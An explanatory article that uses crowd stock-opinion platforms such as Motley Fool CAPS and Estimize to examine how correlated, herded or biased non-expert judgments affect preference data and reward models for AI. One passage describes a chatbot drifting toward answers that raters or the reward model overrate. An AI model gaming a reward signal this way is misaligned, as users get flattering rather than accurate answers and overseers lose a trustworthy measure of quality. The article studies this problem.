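# What crowd stock-opinion platforms teach about using non-expert feedback to train and oversee AI

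## When averaging many judgments works and when it fails

Crowd stock-opinion platforms are websites where many people, most of them amateurs, publish forecasts or opinions about stocks. Members of Motley Fool CAPS pick stocks they expect to do better or worse than the market. Estimize collects forecasts of company earnings, and StockTwits carries short posts about stocks. A site or researcher can combine thousands of these opinions into a single *aggregate*, or consensus, such as an average forecast or a vote share. AI developers also pool opinions. They show people two chatbot answers, ask which is better, and use the choices (*preference data*) to train and rank models. Many of these people are *non-expert raters*, who have no professional knowledge of the subject they are judging.

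Earnings forecasts can be checked against a later outcome, but most ratings of AI answers cannot. Suppose the average forecast on Estimize is that a company will earn $1.10 a share this quarter, and a few weeks later the company reports $1.17, so the crowd was 7 cents too low. The reported figure is the *ground truth*, an outcome against which anyone can score the judgment. When a rater reads two answers to a question about mortgages and prefers the second, usually nothing happens later that would show whether she chose well, though there are exceptions, such as a program that either runs or crashes. A developer with a million such choices may therefore know little about how often people were right, despite having a very precise measure of what they chose.

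Stock platforms are useful for studying crowds because the crowd's mistakes show up in the data. The cause of a mistake determines whether it is likely to appear in preference data too, and a little statistics helps distinguish the causes.

### How much error an average removes

Let n raters estimate the same quantity. Each judgment misses the truth by a *shared bias* b, the same for everyone, plus an error of the rater's own. These individual errors average out to zero over many questions. They have variance s², a measure of their typical size, and any two of them correlate at r. If r = 0, one rater's error carries no information about another's; if r = 1, all raters make the same error. The expected squared error of the plain average is then

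b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The bracket comes from the variance of the summed errors, which contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the total by n² gives s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. If raters are unbiased and independent (b = 0 and r = 0), only s²/n remains, so the average of a hundred raters has a hundredth of the squared error of one rater. This effect is known as the wisdom of crowds. If r is positive, the squared error never falls below b² + s²r, however many people join.

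The same algebra gives an exchange rate between correlated raters and independent ones. As far as individual errors go, n correlated raters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters, an equivalence that Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out for dependent sources of information in general. Take 1,000 raters with r = 0.2. The denominator is 200.8, so the thousand are worth about five. Ten of them would already be worth 3.6, and a hundred 4.8. The ceiling is 1/r, and the last 900 people add less than a fifth of one independent rater.

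*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects correlations much higher than 0.2. In one example, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages the magazine sold, each using the same five pieces of information, and their answers correlated at 0.60 on average. By the formula, the thirteen would be worth 1.6 independent judges. That figure is probably too low, because the formula needs the correlation of their errors, and people's answers also correlate when they all track the truth.

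Measuring that requires questions with known answers, and researchers have recently done it for language models that judge other models' output. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten such judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

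Shared bias (b) and correlated errors (r) are indistinguishable on a single question. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that noise which judges shared would act exactly like a shared bias. Over many questions, correlated errors partly cancel because they push the crowd too high on some and too low on others, while shared bias always pushes in the same direction. The distinction hardly matters for a single earnings forecast, but it matters a great deal for a model trained on a million comparisons, because shared bias affects every one of them.

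Arbuzov also shows how a larger panel can mislead. In his example, twelve evaluators have similar training, and their personal leanings correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of those leanings only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random noise to 0.29 of one person's. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than one person's but almost as biased.

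Even when raters share a bias, averaging their judgments is no worse in expectation than relying on one of them. A lone rater has an expected squared error of b² + s², and averaging n raters with a common bias reduces this by s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n), which is never negative. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, define a wise crowd in roughly this way, as one whose aggregate has a lower expected squared error than a member picked at random. They find that crowds meet this definition under a wide range of conditions, including when members are biased, but a crowd can be wise in this sense and still be badly wrong. Their more practical result is that the most useful person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's. Sometimes a less skilled person with different errors improves the average more than a more skilled person whose errors resemble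 the group's.

### Votes, and whether there is a right answer

Preference data consist of choices, so the voting version of the argument is closer to what AI developers do. The French mathematician Condorcet published it in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. For example, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

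If each voter is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote needs a very large group to be reliable. To be right more than 80% of the time, it needs at least 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, and at least 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*.

Here too, the weak point is independence, which keeping voters apart does not guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and habits of thought, which push their votes in the same direction. A more careful version of the theorem allows for this by distinguishing easy questions, which most people get right, from misleading ones, which most people get wrong. Under that version's assumptions, as a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches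 the share of questions that are easy, plus half the share on which people do no better than a coin toss. If one question in ten is misleading and the rest are easy, even an infinite crowd is wrong one time in ten. Its errors fall on the misleading questions, where a check would be most useful.

The theorem also assumes that one option is correct regardless of what the voters think. Questions of taste, such as which of two birthday poems is better, may have no answer beyond which one most people liked. But one explanation of a drug interaction can be more accurate than another even if most raters prefer the other. An instruction to pick the "better" answer covers both kinds of question. A rater may take it to mean the more accurate answer or the more pleasant one to read, and we can't tell from the vote share which meaning raters used.

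### Herding, salience and popularity

People often blame herding for any crowd that goes wrong. The formulas allow a finer diagnosis.

*Private information* is information one person has that the rest of the crowd has not supplied. *Herding* means moving one's judgment towards what others have said, and so giving one's private information less weight. Herding mainly raises r. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right with probability p, and each sees what earlier people did but not their hints. Ann follows her hint. Bob sees Ann's choice, and if his hint conflicts with it, the two cancel and he follows his own hint. If Ann and Bob both adopt, then Carol, who comes third, should adopt even if her hint points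 the other way, since the evidence is two against one. Because she would adopt whatever her hint was, her choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as Carol, and everyone afterwards adopts too.

Everyone in this story acts sensibly, yet on average fewer than four people act on their own hints before such a cascade begins. A cascade starts when a pair of people like Ann and Bob agree. If each hint is right 60% of the time, their agreement is correct with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. An endless line of people therefore settles on the right choice 69% of the time, while a majority vote of 101 independent people with equally good hints is right 98% of the time.

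Outside the extreme case, herding involves a trade-off, because other people's opinions contain information that often improves a person's own forecast. Suppose seeing earlier forecasts cuts s² from 100 to 64 and raises r from 0.1 to 0.4. Each forecast is now better on average, but the floor for a large crowd, s²r, has risen from 10 to 25.6. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize. Users who saw others' forecasts were individually more accurate, but the consensus was less accurate because the forecasts had less *diversity*, meaning less spread around their own average.

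In *Social Learning and the Accuracy-Risk Trade-off in the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Adjodah, Leng and colleagues, 2020), 2,037 financial professionals predicted the prices of the S&P 500 share index, gold and oil over seven rounds, before and after seeing a chart of other participants' predictions. Groups of predictions that relied more on the chart were less accurate on average, but their accuracy varied less from round to round. In the round that ended on the day of the Brexit vote, relying on others made the predictions more accurate. That was a single round in an unusual month, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

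*Salience* is how strongly something catches the eye, whether or not it is relevant to the question. It mostly raises b, because the same features tend to catch everyone's eye even when raters haven't seen one another's answers. Barber and Odean (2008), in *All That Glitters*, found that individual investors are net buyers of stocks that are in the news, have unusually high trading volume or have just had an extreme one-day return. Their explanation is that buyers have thousands of stocks to choose from and notice only a few, while sellers mostly choose from the few they already own, so attention increases buying more than selling. In a book-chapter version of the article, they add that attention serves people well when the salient features are the ones that matter to the choice.

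How a question is asked can create or remove this kind of bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) let American football fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads, the margins by which favourites must win for bets on them to pay. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, but fans still picked them too often, even when they knew about the disadvantage, and the bias grew as the season went on. The bias vanished when fans instead estimated how many points one team would win by. When choosing against the spread, fans apparently answered the easier question of which team was better. Davis-Stober and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found that the betting crowd still beat its average member, though that is a low bar. Preference data also come from choices between two options, so raters could likewise answer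 an easy question, such as which answer looks more thorough, in place of a hard one.

Popularity is how many people choose, follow or approve something, not how good it is. It changes what a platform counts, or whose opinion counts most. A tally of likes or shareholders records choices, and people may choose something because it is already at the top of a list. *A normative theory of luck* describes how this rich-get-richer effect can make the opinions people express differ from their private ones, so much that the worse of two things becomes the more popular.

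Popular people also distort the aggregate by influencing what others think. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models this by giving one member a fixed extra share of influence over the group's estimate and spreading the rest evenly. If that share is a third, 1,000 otherwise independent raters are only about as accurate as nine with equal influence, because a third of one person's error enters the estimate and nothing cancels it. But the paper also reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence sometimes helped. Groups with more of it had smaller errors on tasks where a few people made wildly high guesses, which a plain average weights as heavily as any other guess.

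### What it means to beat the market price

An earnings forecast can be scored against the earnings the company reports, but a stock pick needs a benchmark, because most shares rise in a good year whether or not the person who picked them had any insight. Suppose a stock usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises 10% in a year, an investor would expect the stock to rise about 12% (leaving interest rates aside). If it rises 15%, the extra 3 percentage points are its *abnormal return*, or alpha, which is the part of the return that general market movements and known risk factors do not explain. Researchers usually adjust for several such factors, including company size, and average over many picks, because the abnormal return on any one stock is mostly noise.

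Beating this benchmark is hard because the market price also comes from a crowd, one with money at stake. Primicerio, Challet and Gualdi (2017), in *Wisdom of the institutional crowd*, call efficient pricing an obvious instance of crowd wisdom in finance; on that view, current prices are the best possible estimates and reflect all available information. If a website's members only repeated what traders already knew, the price would already reflect it, and their picks would earn no abnormal return on average. A reliably positive abnormal return after the picks appear is therefore evidence that the members added information.

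A positive score does not prove that the crowd was well informed. The crowd may have taken a risk that the researchers' factors miss, or its followers may have pushed the price up by buying, in which case the gain should later reverse. And a well-informed crowd will score zero if the price already reflects everything it knows.

Preference data have no equivalent of a stock price. When 70% of raters prefer an answer, there is no existing estimate of its quality that they had to improve on.

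### How choices become a training signal

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers collect prompts, have a model write two or more answers to each, and ask raters to choose the one they prefer. They then train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the crowd of raters at this stage, so no person needs to look at each answer.

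The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every answer a score u and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Developers can use the same formula to rank chatbots by giving each chatbot, rather than each answer, a score.

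The formula gives the same result whether or not the 75 were right. If A and B are equally accurate but three-quarters of raters prefer A because it is longer, the gap is still 1.1, and ten thousand more raters with the same leaning would only make that estimate more precise. (How strongly real raters favour length is an empirical question.) The scores also don't show how much raters disagree. They come out equal if half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, just as they would if nobody could tell the answers apart.

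Training then makes the problem worse by selecting for high scores. In general, as Arbuzov explains, when candidates are equally good, the highest score goes to the one that is most overrated. A chatbot trained to maximise the reward model's score will therefore drift towards the kinds of answer that the raters or the reward model overrate.

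## Motley Fool CAPS: what five million amateur stock picks predicted

The Motley Fool, an American publisher of investment newsletters, launched CAPS in November 2006. Members chose a company, predicted whether its shares would "outperform" or "underperform" the market, and picked a time frame ranging from a few weeks to more than five years. For most of the period researchers have studied, members could pick only companies worth at least $100 million whose shares cost at least $1.50.

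Members earned a reputation but no money. CAPS scored them on how their picks performed, published each member's percentile rank and full history, and labelled the top fifth "All Stars". It also combined the picks into a one-to-five-star rating for each stock, giving more weight to members with better records. Members could look up each other's picks, so nothing in the design prevented herding.

*The "CAPS" Prediction System and Stock Market Returns* (Avery, Chevalier and Zeckhauser, 2016) tests whether about five million CAPS picks from November 2006 to the end of 2011 predicted returns. It puts the number of pickers at more than 60,000, which is probably too low, because Avery and colleagues (2009) gave the same figure for just the first 1.2 million picks, and a 2011 version of the study counted 113,154 usernames (though one person can have several).

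About 82% of CAPS picks were positive, but on average the positive picks did not predict outperformance. In their April 2015 manuscript, Avery and colleagues report that stocks with a new "outperform" pick returned −0.11% over the next three months, while companies of similar size returned +0.16%. Stocks with a new "underperform" pick returned −2.09%.

### Share of votes and number of votes

Those averages treat every pick separately. To measure the crowd's opinion of each stock, Avery and colleagues took all stocks with at least ten picks in the previous three months and sorted them into fifths each trading day by the share of those picks that were positive. An investor who always held the top fifth would have gained 41.0% from 2007 to 2011, and one who always held the bottom fifth would have lost 29.8%. The three fifths in between, from least to most favored, gained 3.0%, 17.0% and 23.4%.

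Members might simply have liked a type of stock that did well in those years. To check, the study regressed each group's daily return on four known factors:

r − r_f = α + β₁(market) + β₂(size) + β₃(value) + β₄(momentum) + error

Here r is the group's return and r_f is the interest rate on a safe investment. The four factors are the day's return on the whole market (minus r_f), on small companies relative to large ones, on cheap stocks relative to expensive ones, and on recent winners relative to recent losers. α is the abnormal return, the part the factors don't explain. It was +0.029% a day for the top fifth and −0.021% for the bottom fifth, a gap of 12.8% a year. Given the standard error, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The manuscript's text gives the daily figures as 28 and 23 basis points (hundredths of a percent), but its table implies 2.9 and 2.1. The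 larger numbers would make the gap about 128% a year.

Such an over-optimistic crowd can still rank stocks well if its optimism raises every stock's share of positive picks by the same amount, because the order of the stocks doesn't change. A bias harms a ranking only when it favours some items over others. The study contains an example of this, because Avery and colleagues also sorted the stocks by the raw number of positive picks and, separately, by the raw number of negative ones.

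| Stocks sorted by | α of least favoured fifth, per day | α of most favoured fifth, per day | Gap per day | Gap per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of picks that are positive | −0.021% | +0.029% | 0.050% | 13% |
| Number of positive picks | −0.004% | +0.006% | 0.009% | 2% |
| Number of negative picks (fewest = most favoured) | −0.021% | +0.032% | 0.052% | 13% |

The number of positive picks measures a stock's popularity, and it predicted almost nothing. A famous company with 900 positive and 300 negative picks would have twenty times as many positive picks as an obscure one with 45 positive and 1 negative, but a smaller share of its picks would be positive (75% versus 98%). The regressions suggest that the count did largely measure fame. Although the comparison held company size roughly constant, the stocks with the most positive picks moved much more like the shares of large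 companies than those with the fewest did.

A gap of 2% a year can't be distinguished statistically from zero or from a modest positive effect, so the count may have contained a little information. The 2011 version of the study found a worse result for positive picks in the period up to June 2009. When Avery and colleagues let the factor coefficients change every half-year, the stocks with the most positive picks did significantly worse than those with the fewest, by 0.055% a day. The stocks with the fewest negative picks beat those with the most by 0.069% a day.

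Larger companies attract more picks of both kinds, so fame should have spoiled the count of negative picks too. It is less clear why it didn't. Members may have chosen "outperform" almost by default for companies they had heard of and liked, but needed a specific reason to choose "underperform". Fewer than one pick in five was negative, which fits this explanation, but the study has no data on members' reasons, so this is a guess.

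The lesson about counting is better supported. When more people see some items than others, total approvals partly measure exposure. Dividing approvals by the number of people who gave an opinion removes much of that distortion, but it requires recording disapproval too, for example with a thumbs-down button on a chatbot's answers.

### Why the information was not already in prices

If the picks contained valuable information, Avery and colleagues argue, members gave it away because each member's information was too imprecise to be worth trading on. Suppose a member has a hunch that a stock will beat the market by 1%, but buying and later selling it would cost 1.5%. The member would lose money by trading on the hunch but can post it for free. A few hundred such hunches, with their individual errors averaged out, may be worth more than the cost of a trade. Acting fully on one hunch would also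 mean putting a lot of money into a single stock, which is risky even when the hunch is good.

Negative opinions are even harder to trade on. A shareholder who turns pessimistic can sell, but most people don't own the stock. They would have to sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, ideally at a lower price. The lender charges a fee, and if the price rises, the potential loss is unlimited. Most amateurs with a low opinion of a company therefore do nothing, and the price mainly reflects the views of people who like it. On CAPS, a negative opinion was as easy to record as a positive one.

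Separate evidence suggests that amateur pessimists have useful information about stocks. *Retail Short Selling and Stock Prices* (Kelley and Tetlock, 2016) used data on millions of trades to study amateurs who actually sold short. A portfolio that copied their short sales each week earned 9% a year after risk adjustment, and the sales predicted returns for up to a year. The predictions were best for small stocks and for stocks that other amateurs were buying heavily.

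Short selling can't be the whole explanation. It accounts for disliked stocks being too expensive, but more than half of the gap in the last row of the table comes from stocks that almost nobody had rated negatively. Those stocks earned an abnormal return of about 8% a year, and anyone could have bought them without borrowing a share. Trading costs and imprecise information must explain that part of the gap, unless the four factors missed some risk that these stocks carried.

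### How well the result holds up

The gap varied widely from year to year. In raw returns, the top fifth of stocks by crowd rating beat the bottom fifth by 33 percentage points in 2007, 2 in 2008, 19 in 2009, less than 2 in 2010 and 16 in 2011. In the 2008 crash, the top fifth lost 37.0% and the bottom fifth lost 39.2%, so the ranking gave almost no protection.

CAPS's own star ratings did worse than a simple ranking of stocks by number of negative picks. In the second half of 2008, according to the 2011 version of the study, five-star stocks performed worst and one-star stocks performed best. The simple ranking got the direction right in all five half-years from January 2007 to June 2009. The star formula may have given extra weight to members whose style had suited the market before the crash, but this is speculation, since the formula is secret and the reversal happened only once.

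After risk adjustment, the gap was about 16% a year among companies worth less than $1 billion and about 7% among larger ones. Shares in small companies usually cost more to trade, which would make the larger gap harder to profit from, and the study deducts no trading costs. But an investor would not have needed to trade every day, since the gap was still about 12% a year with monthly updates to the portfolios and about 10% with quarterly updates. This slow decline also makes it less likely that the picks worked only because followers briefly moved prices.

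A second CAPS study, *Expert Stock Picker* (Hill and Ready-Campbell, 2011), looked at members individually. Across about two million picks from 2007 to 2009, the average member's picks matched the stock's direction the next day only 49.1% of the time. The test was rather unfair, because members were predicting performance relative to the market, often over months or years, and most were optimistic during a period that included a crash. Still, it shows how little skill any one member needed.

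Hill and Ready-Campbell also let the whole crowd choose a portfolio, which lost 23.2% from June to late December 2008 while the S&P 500 lost 35.5%. On the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return by its variability, the crowd did slightly worse than the index. Following only the 40 or so members with the best results over the previous 60 trading days produced an average Sharpe ratio of 0.87, against 0.08 for the index. But that strategy held each stock for about two days, and the figures again leave out trading costs. When the researchers ranked members on a whole year's record and held the picks for months, better-ranked members had no clear advantage.

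There appears to be no study of CAPS picks made after 2011. Patterns in stock returns usually weaken after the period in which researchers discovered them. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) found that about half of the predictability typically survives. If CAPS were typical, the gap would have fallen to around 6% a year, before costs. It could easily have fallen further, since the crowd was shrinking, with picks dropping from 1.36 million in 2008 to 535,000 in 2011.

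### Seeking Alpha: long articles and their comments

Seeking Alpha, another American investment site, collects opinions as articles, which average 675 words and which editors review before publication. Authors must disclose their identity and, since 2010, whether they own the stocks they discuss. From 2011 the site paid them $10 per thousand page views. Any reader can reply in the comments.

*Wisdom of Crowds* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2014) covers 97,070 single-stock articles published between 2005 and 2012, and 459,679 comments that readers posted within about two days of publication. It measures each text's opinion by the percentage of its words on a list of negative financial terms. The measure is crude, but it is easy to repeat and leaves no room for the researchers' own judgment. Negative terms made up an average of 1.25% of the words in articles and 1.75% in comments.

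When the percentage of negative words in articles was one point higher (about seven extra words in a typical article), the stock's abnormal return over the next three months was 0.33 percentage points lower. One extra point in the comments predicted a return a further 0.19 points lower. Chen and colleagues excluded the first two days after publication, so these returns don't include readers' immediate reaction. Buying the stocks with the least negative articles and shorting those with the most negative would have earned about 6.6% a year, roughly half the CAPS figure.

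Negative words in the comments predicted returns more strongly for stocks with more comments. An extra point of negative words predicted a return 0.12 points lower for stocks with only one or two comments, and 0.51 points lower for those with about twenty. More opinions seem to have made the average more informative, as we would expect from the formulas for averaging. But stocks that attract many comments differ from those that attract few, so crowd size may not be the only cause.

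As on CAPS, the negative opinions were the informative ones, and the percentage of positive words did not reliably predict anything. Here the reason may simply be that writers often use positive words to say something negative ("not perfect"), which makes praise harder to measure accurately than criticism.

Seeking Alpha has a large audience, so readers may have moved prices by acting on what they read. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the articles against company earnings, which readers can't change by trading shares. For 3,621 quarterly announcements, they looked at articles published from thirty to three days beforehand. One extra percentage point of negative words predicted earnings that fell short of professional analysts' forecasts by an additional 0.23% to 0.27% of the share price, or about 12 cents on a $50 share. This is the best evidence from any of these sites that amateurs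 knew something about companies that professionals had missed. Returns also showed no sign of reversing, even over three years, as they would have if readers' trading alone had moved prices.

Later studies of Seeking Alpha have mixed results, partly because they test different things. LeCompte's *Informativeness of Seeking Alpha Articles for Stock Returns* summarises a test on 350,095 articles from 2004 to October 2018. Stocks with the most favourable articles beat those with the least favourable by 0.62% a month after risk adjustment and before costs. This is close to the original result, but it is only partly a new test because the period includes all the years of the first study.

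In *Investor sentiment and stock returns*, Lachana and Schröder (2025) used the site's general market commentary from 2006 to 2020 to predict the whole stock market. The tone of the articles predicted returns over the next few days, but much of the effect then reversed, and they conclude that it mostly reflected mood. The two findings are compatible. An amateur may well notice something about one company that few others have, perhaps because she works in its industry. Private information about the entire market is much harder to get, and opinions about the market are more likely to rise and fall together.

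### Sharewise: a result that looks too good

The largest of these data sets comes from Sharewise, a website whose users recommend buying or selling a stock and name a target price. The site combines the targets into a consensus that gives more weight to users with better and longer track records. In *Swarm intelligence?*, Breitmayer, Massari and Pelster analysed 14.9 million assessments of 10,452 stocks from August 2007 to July 2015. Each month they ranked stocks by how far the consensus target was above or below the current price. Buying the top third and shorting the bottom third earned an abnormal return of about 3.3% a month.

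That compounds to nearly 48% a year, almost four times the CAPS gap. The standard error implies that the monthly return was also remarkably steady, typically varying by only about 2.5 percentage points over a period that included the financial crisis. Few investment strategies come close to that, so the result should be checked for errors before anyone tries to explain it.

Other results in the same paper are much weaker. The correlation between the predicted price change and the stock's actual return over six months was 0.025, so predictions explained less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in returns. In a regression that follows each stock over time, a predicted change 10 percentage points higher went with a six-month return 0.9 points higher. Predictions for stocks the crowd expected to rise averaged about 85 points higher than predictions for stocks it expected to fall, so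 this regression would imply a difference in returns of about 8 points over six months, while the portfolio result implies more than 21. The two methods compare different things and needn't agree exactly, but the paper doesn't explain the wide gap between their results.

There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. Breitmayer and colleagues deduct no trading costs, although the portfolio changes every month and includes short positions in stocks from many countries. When they ran the abnormal-return regressions separately for each country, they found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, France and Australia but not in the United Kingdom.

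The smaller claim, that the consensus contained some information, is more believable. The result held after controlling for analysts' opinions and earnings surprises, and, as on Seeking Alpha, it was stronger in the regressions for stocks with more opinions. The raw recommendations were about as lopsided as those on CAPS, with roughly 140 to buy for every 30 to sell.

Even if the 3.3% were exactly right, nobody outside Sharewise could tell how much of it to credit to the crowd, because the company gave the researchers only its daily consensus, without individual users' forecasts or the weighting formula. The result might come from the judgment of a great many users, or from a formula that finds a few good ones and largely ignores the rest. It is also unclear how many of the 14.9 million assessments were independent, because Sharewise showed users the crowd's current target price before they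 entered their own.

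## Estimize: hiding other people's forecasts

Estimize, like Sharewise, used to show users the crowd's current answer before they gave their own. It also logged which pages each user opened, and in 2015 it let two researchers hide the crowd's answer from randomly chosen users. The logs and the experiment make it possible to measure how herding affected the crowd's accuracy.

Estimize opened in 2011. About a third of the users Da and Huang studied were financial professionals, and the others included many students and people working in technology. Users earned points, and occasionally a prize such as an Apple Watch, for beating the Wall Street consensus, the average forecast of professional analysts. A company's page showed its past earnings, the Wall Street consensus, the Estimize consensus and every user's forecast so far.

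Da and Huang's main data are 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings releases between March 2012 and March 2015. They counted a user as having looked at the other forecasts if she kept the company's page open for more than five seconds before making her own. By this measure, users had looked at the other forecasts before making 36% of the forecasts in the average release.

Users who looked at other people's forecasts came about 0.7 cents a share closer to the company's actual earnings than users who didn't look, for the same release. The difference was 0.3 cents after allowing for differences between users. But in 59% of releases, the average forecast of users who had not looked was more accurate than the average of those who had. This comparison somewhat favors the users who had not looked, because they were usually the larger group, and larger groups have more accurate averages.

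Da and Huang also compared whole releases. They estimate that the consensus would be about 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone looked at others' forecasts than if nobody did, a large difference given that the median error is 3 cents. However, people may look more often when a company is hard to predict, so measuring the crowd's error relative to Wall Street's on the same release should be a fairer test. This reduces the estimated effect to about 0.8 cents.

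### Why better forecasts can make a worse average

The explanation begins with how users weighed their private information. Suppose a user's forecast is

f = ky + (1 − k)c

where y is the figure her private information suggests, c is the current consensus, and k is the weight she gives to y. Some weight h would make her own expected error as small as possible. If we regress forecast errors on f − c, the distance between the forecast and the consensus, the slope is 1 − h/k. It was 0.42 for users who had not looked and 0.15 for those who had. They therefore gave their private information about 1.7 and 1.2 times the ideal weight, respectively.

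Users who looked at other people's forecasts came closer to giving their own information the weight that would make their individual forecasts most accurate. The consensus benefits when they give it more weight than that, because a forecast that mostly repeats the current consensus adds little. Overconfidence can therefore improve the consensus even though it makes the overconfident person's forecast less accurate.

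A piece of algebra shows exactly how the average can get worse while its members get better. Let z be the actual earnings, fᵢ each person's forecast, and c now the average of all the forecasts. Each person's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − z = (fᵢ − c) + (c − z)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term, 2(fᵢ − c)(c − z), averages to zero because the forecasts' deviations from their own average cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

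(c − z)² = average of (fᵢ − z)² − average of (fᵢ − c)²

or, in words,

squared consensus error = average squared individual error − diversity

Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share. Three people forecast independently, and three others herd around a number that is a little too high.

| Forecasts | Consensus | Average squared individual error | Diversity | Squared consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
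| Independent: $0.80, $1.00, $1.26 | $1.02 | 358.7 | 354.7 | 4 |
| Herded: $1.05, $1.08, $1.11 | $1.08 | 70 | 6 | 64 |

The last three columns are in squared cents. Individual herded forecasts are much closer to the truth on average, but their errors are all in the same direction. Two of the independent forecasters are off by 20 and 26 cents in opposite directions, so their errors almost cancel. The independent group's consensus misses by 2 cents, compared with 8 for the herded group's.

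The same thing happened on Estimize. The forecasts of users who had looked at other people's forecasts had a smaller average squared error than those of users who hadn't in 54% of releases, but were more diverse in only 41%.

Diversity alone doesn't make the consensus more accurate. Adding a joke forecast of $5.00 to the independent group would greatly increase its diversity, but it would increase the average individual error even more, and the consensus would rise to about $2.02. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) uses the identity to show that social influence improves the consensus if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. Which falls more depends on the crowd and the question, so it has to be measured.

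### The blind experiment

Users chose whether to look at other users' forecasts, and those with little private information may have looked more often. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For some stocks, they hid the Estimize consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly selected users until they had made their own forecast. These "blind" users could still see the Wall Street consensus, so their forecasts were not fully independent.

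The researchers matched each blind forecast with the one closest to it in time from a user who could see everything, so the two groups were always the same size. They kept the 103 releases with at least 15 such pairs. In both groups, about 27% of the forecasters were professionals, and their past forecasts had missed by about 11 cents on average.

Individual blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate, but the blind consensus was more accurate in 62 of the 103 releases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result. A one-tailed sign test gives about 0.02, which is the chance of getting at least 62 heads in 103 tosses of a fair coin. This is reasonable evidence that hiding the forecasts helped, but much weaker than a p-value below 0.0001 would be.

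Blind users could see the full page, including everyone else's forecasts, as soon as they had submitted their own, which they could then revise. In a pilot covering 13 of the 103 releases, many revised immediately, and a regression suggests that they moved roughly halfway towards the consensus. The consensus of these users' blind forecasts was more accurate than that of their revised forecasts for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie.

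The blind consensus was more accurate for ten of the 13 companies, but mostly by tiny amounts. The largest gain was 1.3 cents, for Goldman Sachs, and the gain for Apple was a hundredth of a cent. The ten gains add up to 3.2 cents, and the two losses cancel them out, mainly because the blind consensus for Gilead, a drug company, was 2.9 cents worse. Averaged over all 13 companies, both versions of the consensus missed by 22.9 cents. Hiding forecasts did little to change most of that error. For Goldman Sachs, the crowd's forecast was about $1.67 too low either way.

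### What happened when the whole site went blind

Estimize found the results convincing enough to change the site. Since November 2015, it has initially hidden other users' forecasts from everyone. Da and Huang compared the site's accuracy before the experiment and after the switch, using the same 1,641 stocks and the same quarters of the year. The Estimize consensus had beaten Wall Street's 56.7% of the time, and it now did so 64.1% of the time. (The article's text ends the later period in October 2016, but a note under the table ends it in February.)

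| Forecasts in the consensus | Beat Wall Street before | Beat Wall Street after | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 54.9% | 64.2% | 9.4 |
| 10 to 30 | 56.5% | 64.4% | 7.9 |
| More than 30 | 62.4% | 66.7% | 4.3 |

The smaller gain for the largest crowds is surprising. Correlated errors matter most in large crowds, so hiding forecasts should help those crowds most. Perhaps Wall Street also predicts companies with many forecasts well, which leaves less room for improvement. The pattern may also be noise. The last row has only 210 stocks, and a rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the difference between 9.4 and 4.3 could be due to chance.

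A before-and-after comparison is also weaker than an experiment, because other things may have changed at the same time. Comparing Estimize with Wall Street accounts for changes that affected both, such as an unusually unpredictable year for earnings, but not for changes in who used Estimize or how seriously they took it. Still, the improvement is in the direction you would expect from the randomised experiment, and it appears in crowds of every size, so an increase in the number of forecasts cannot explain it.

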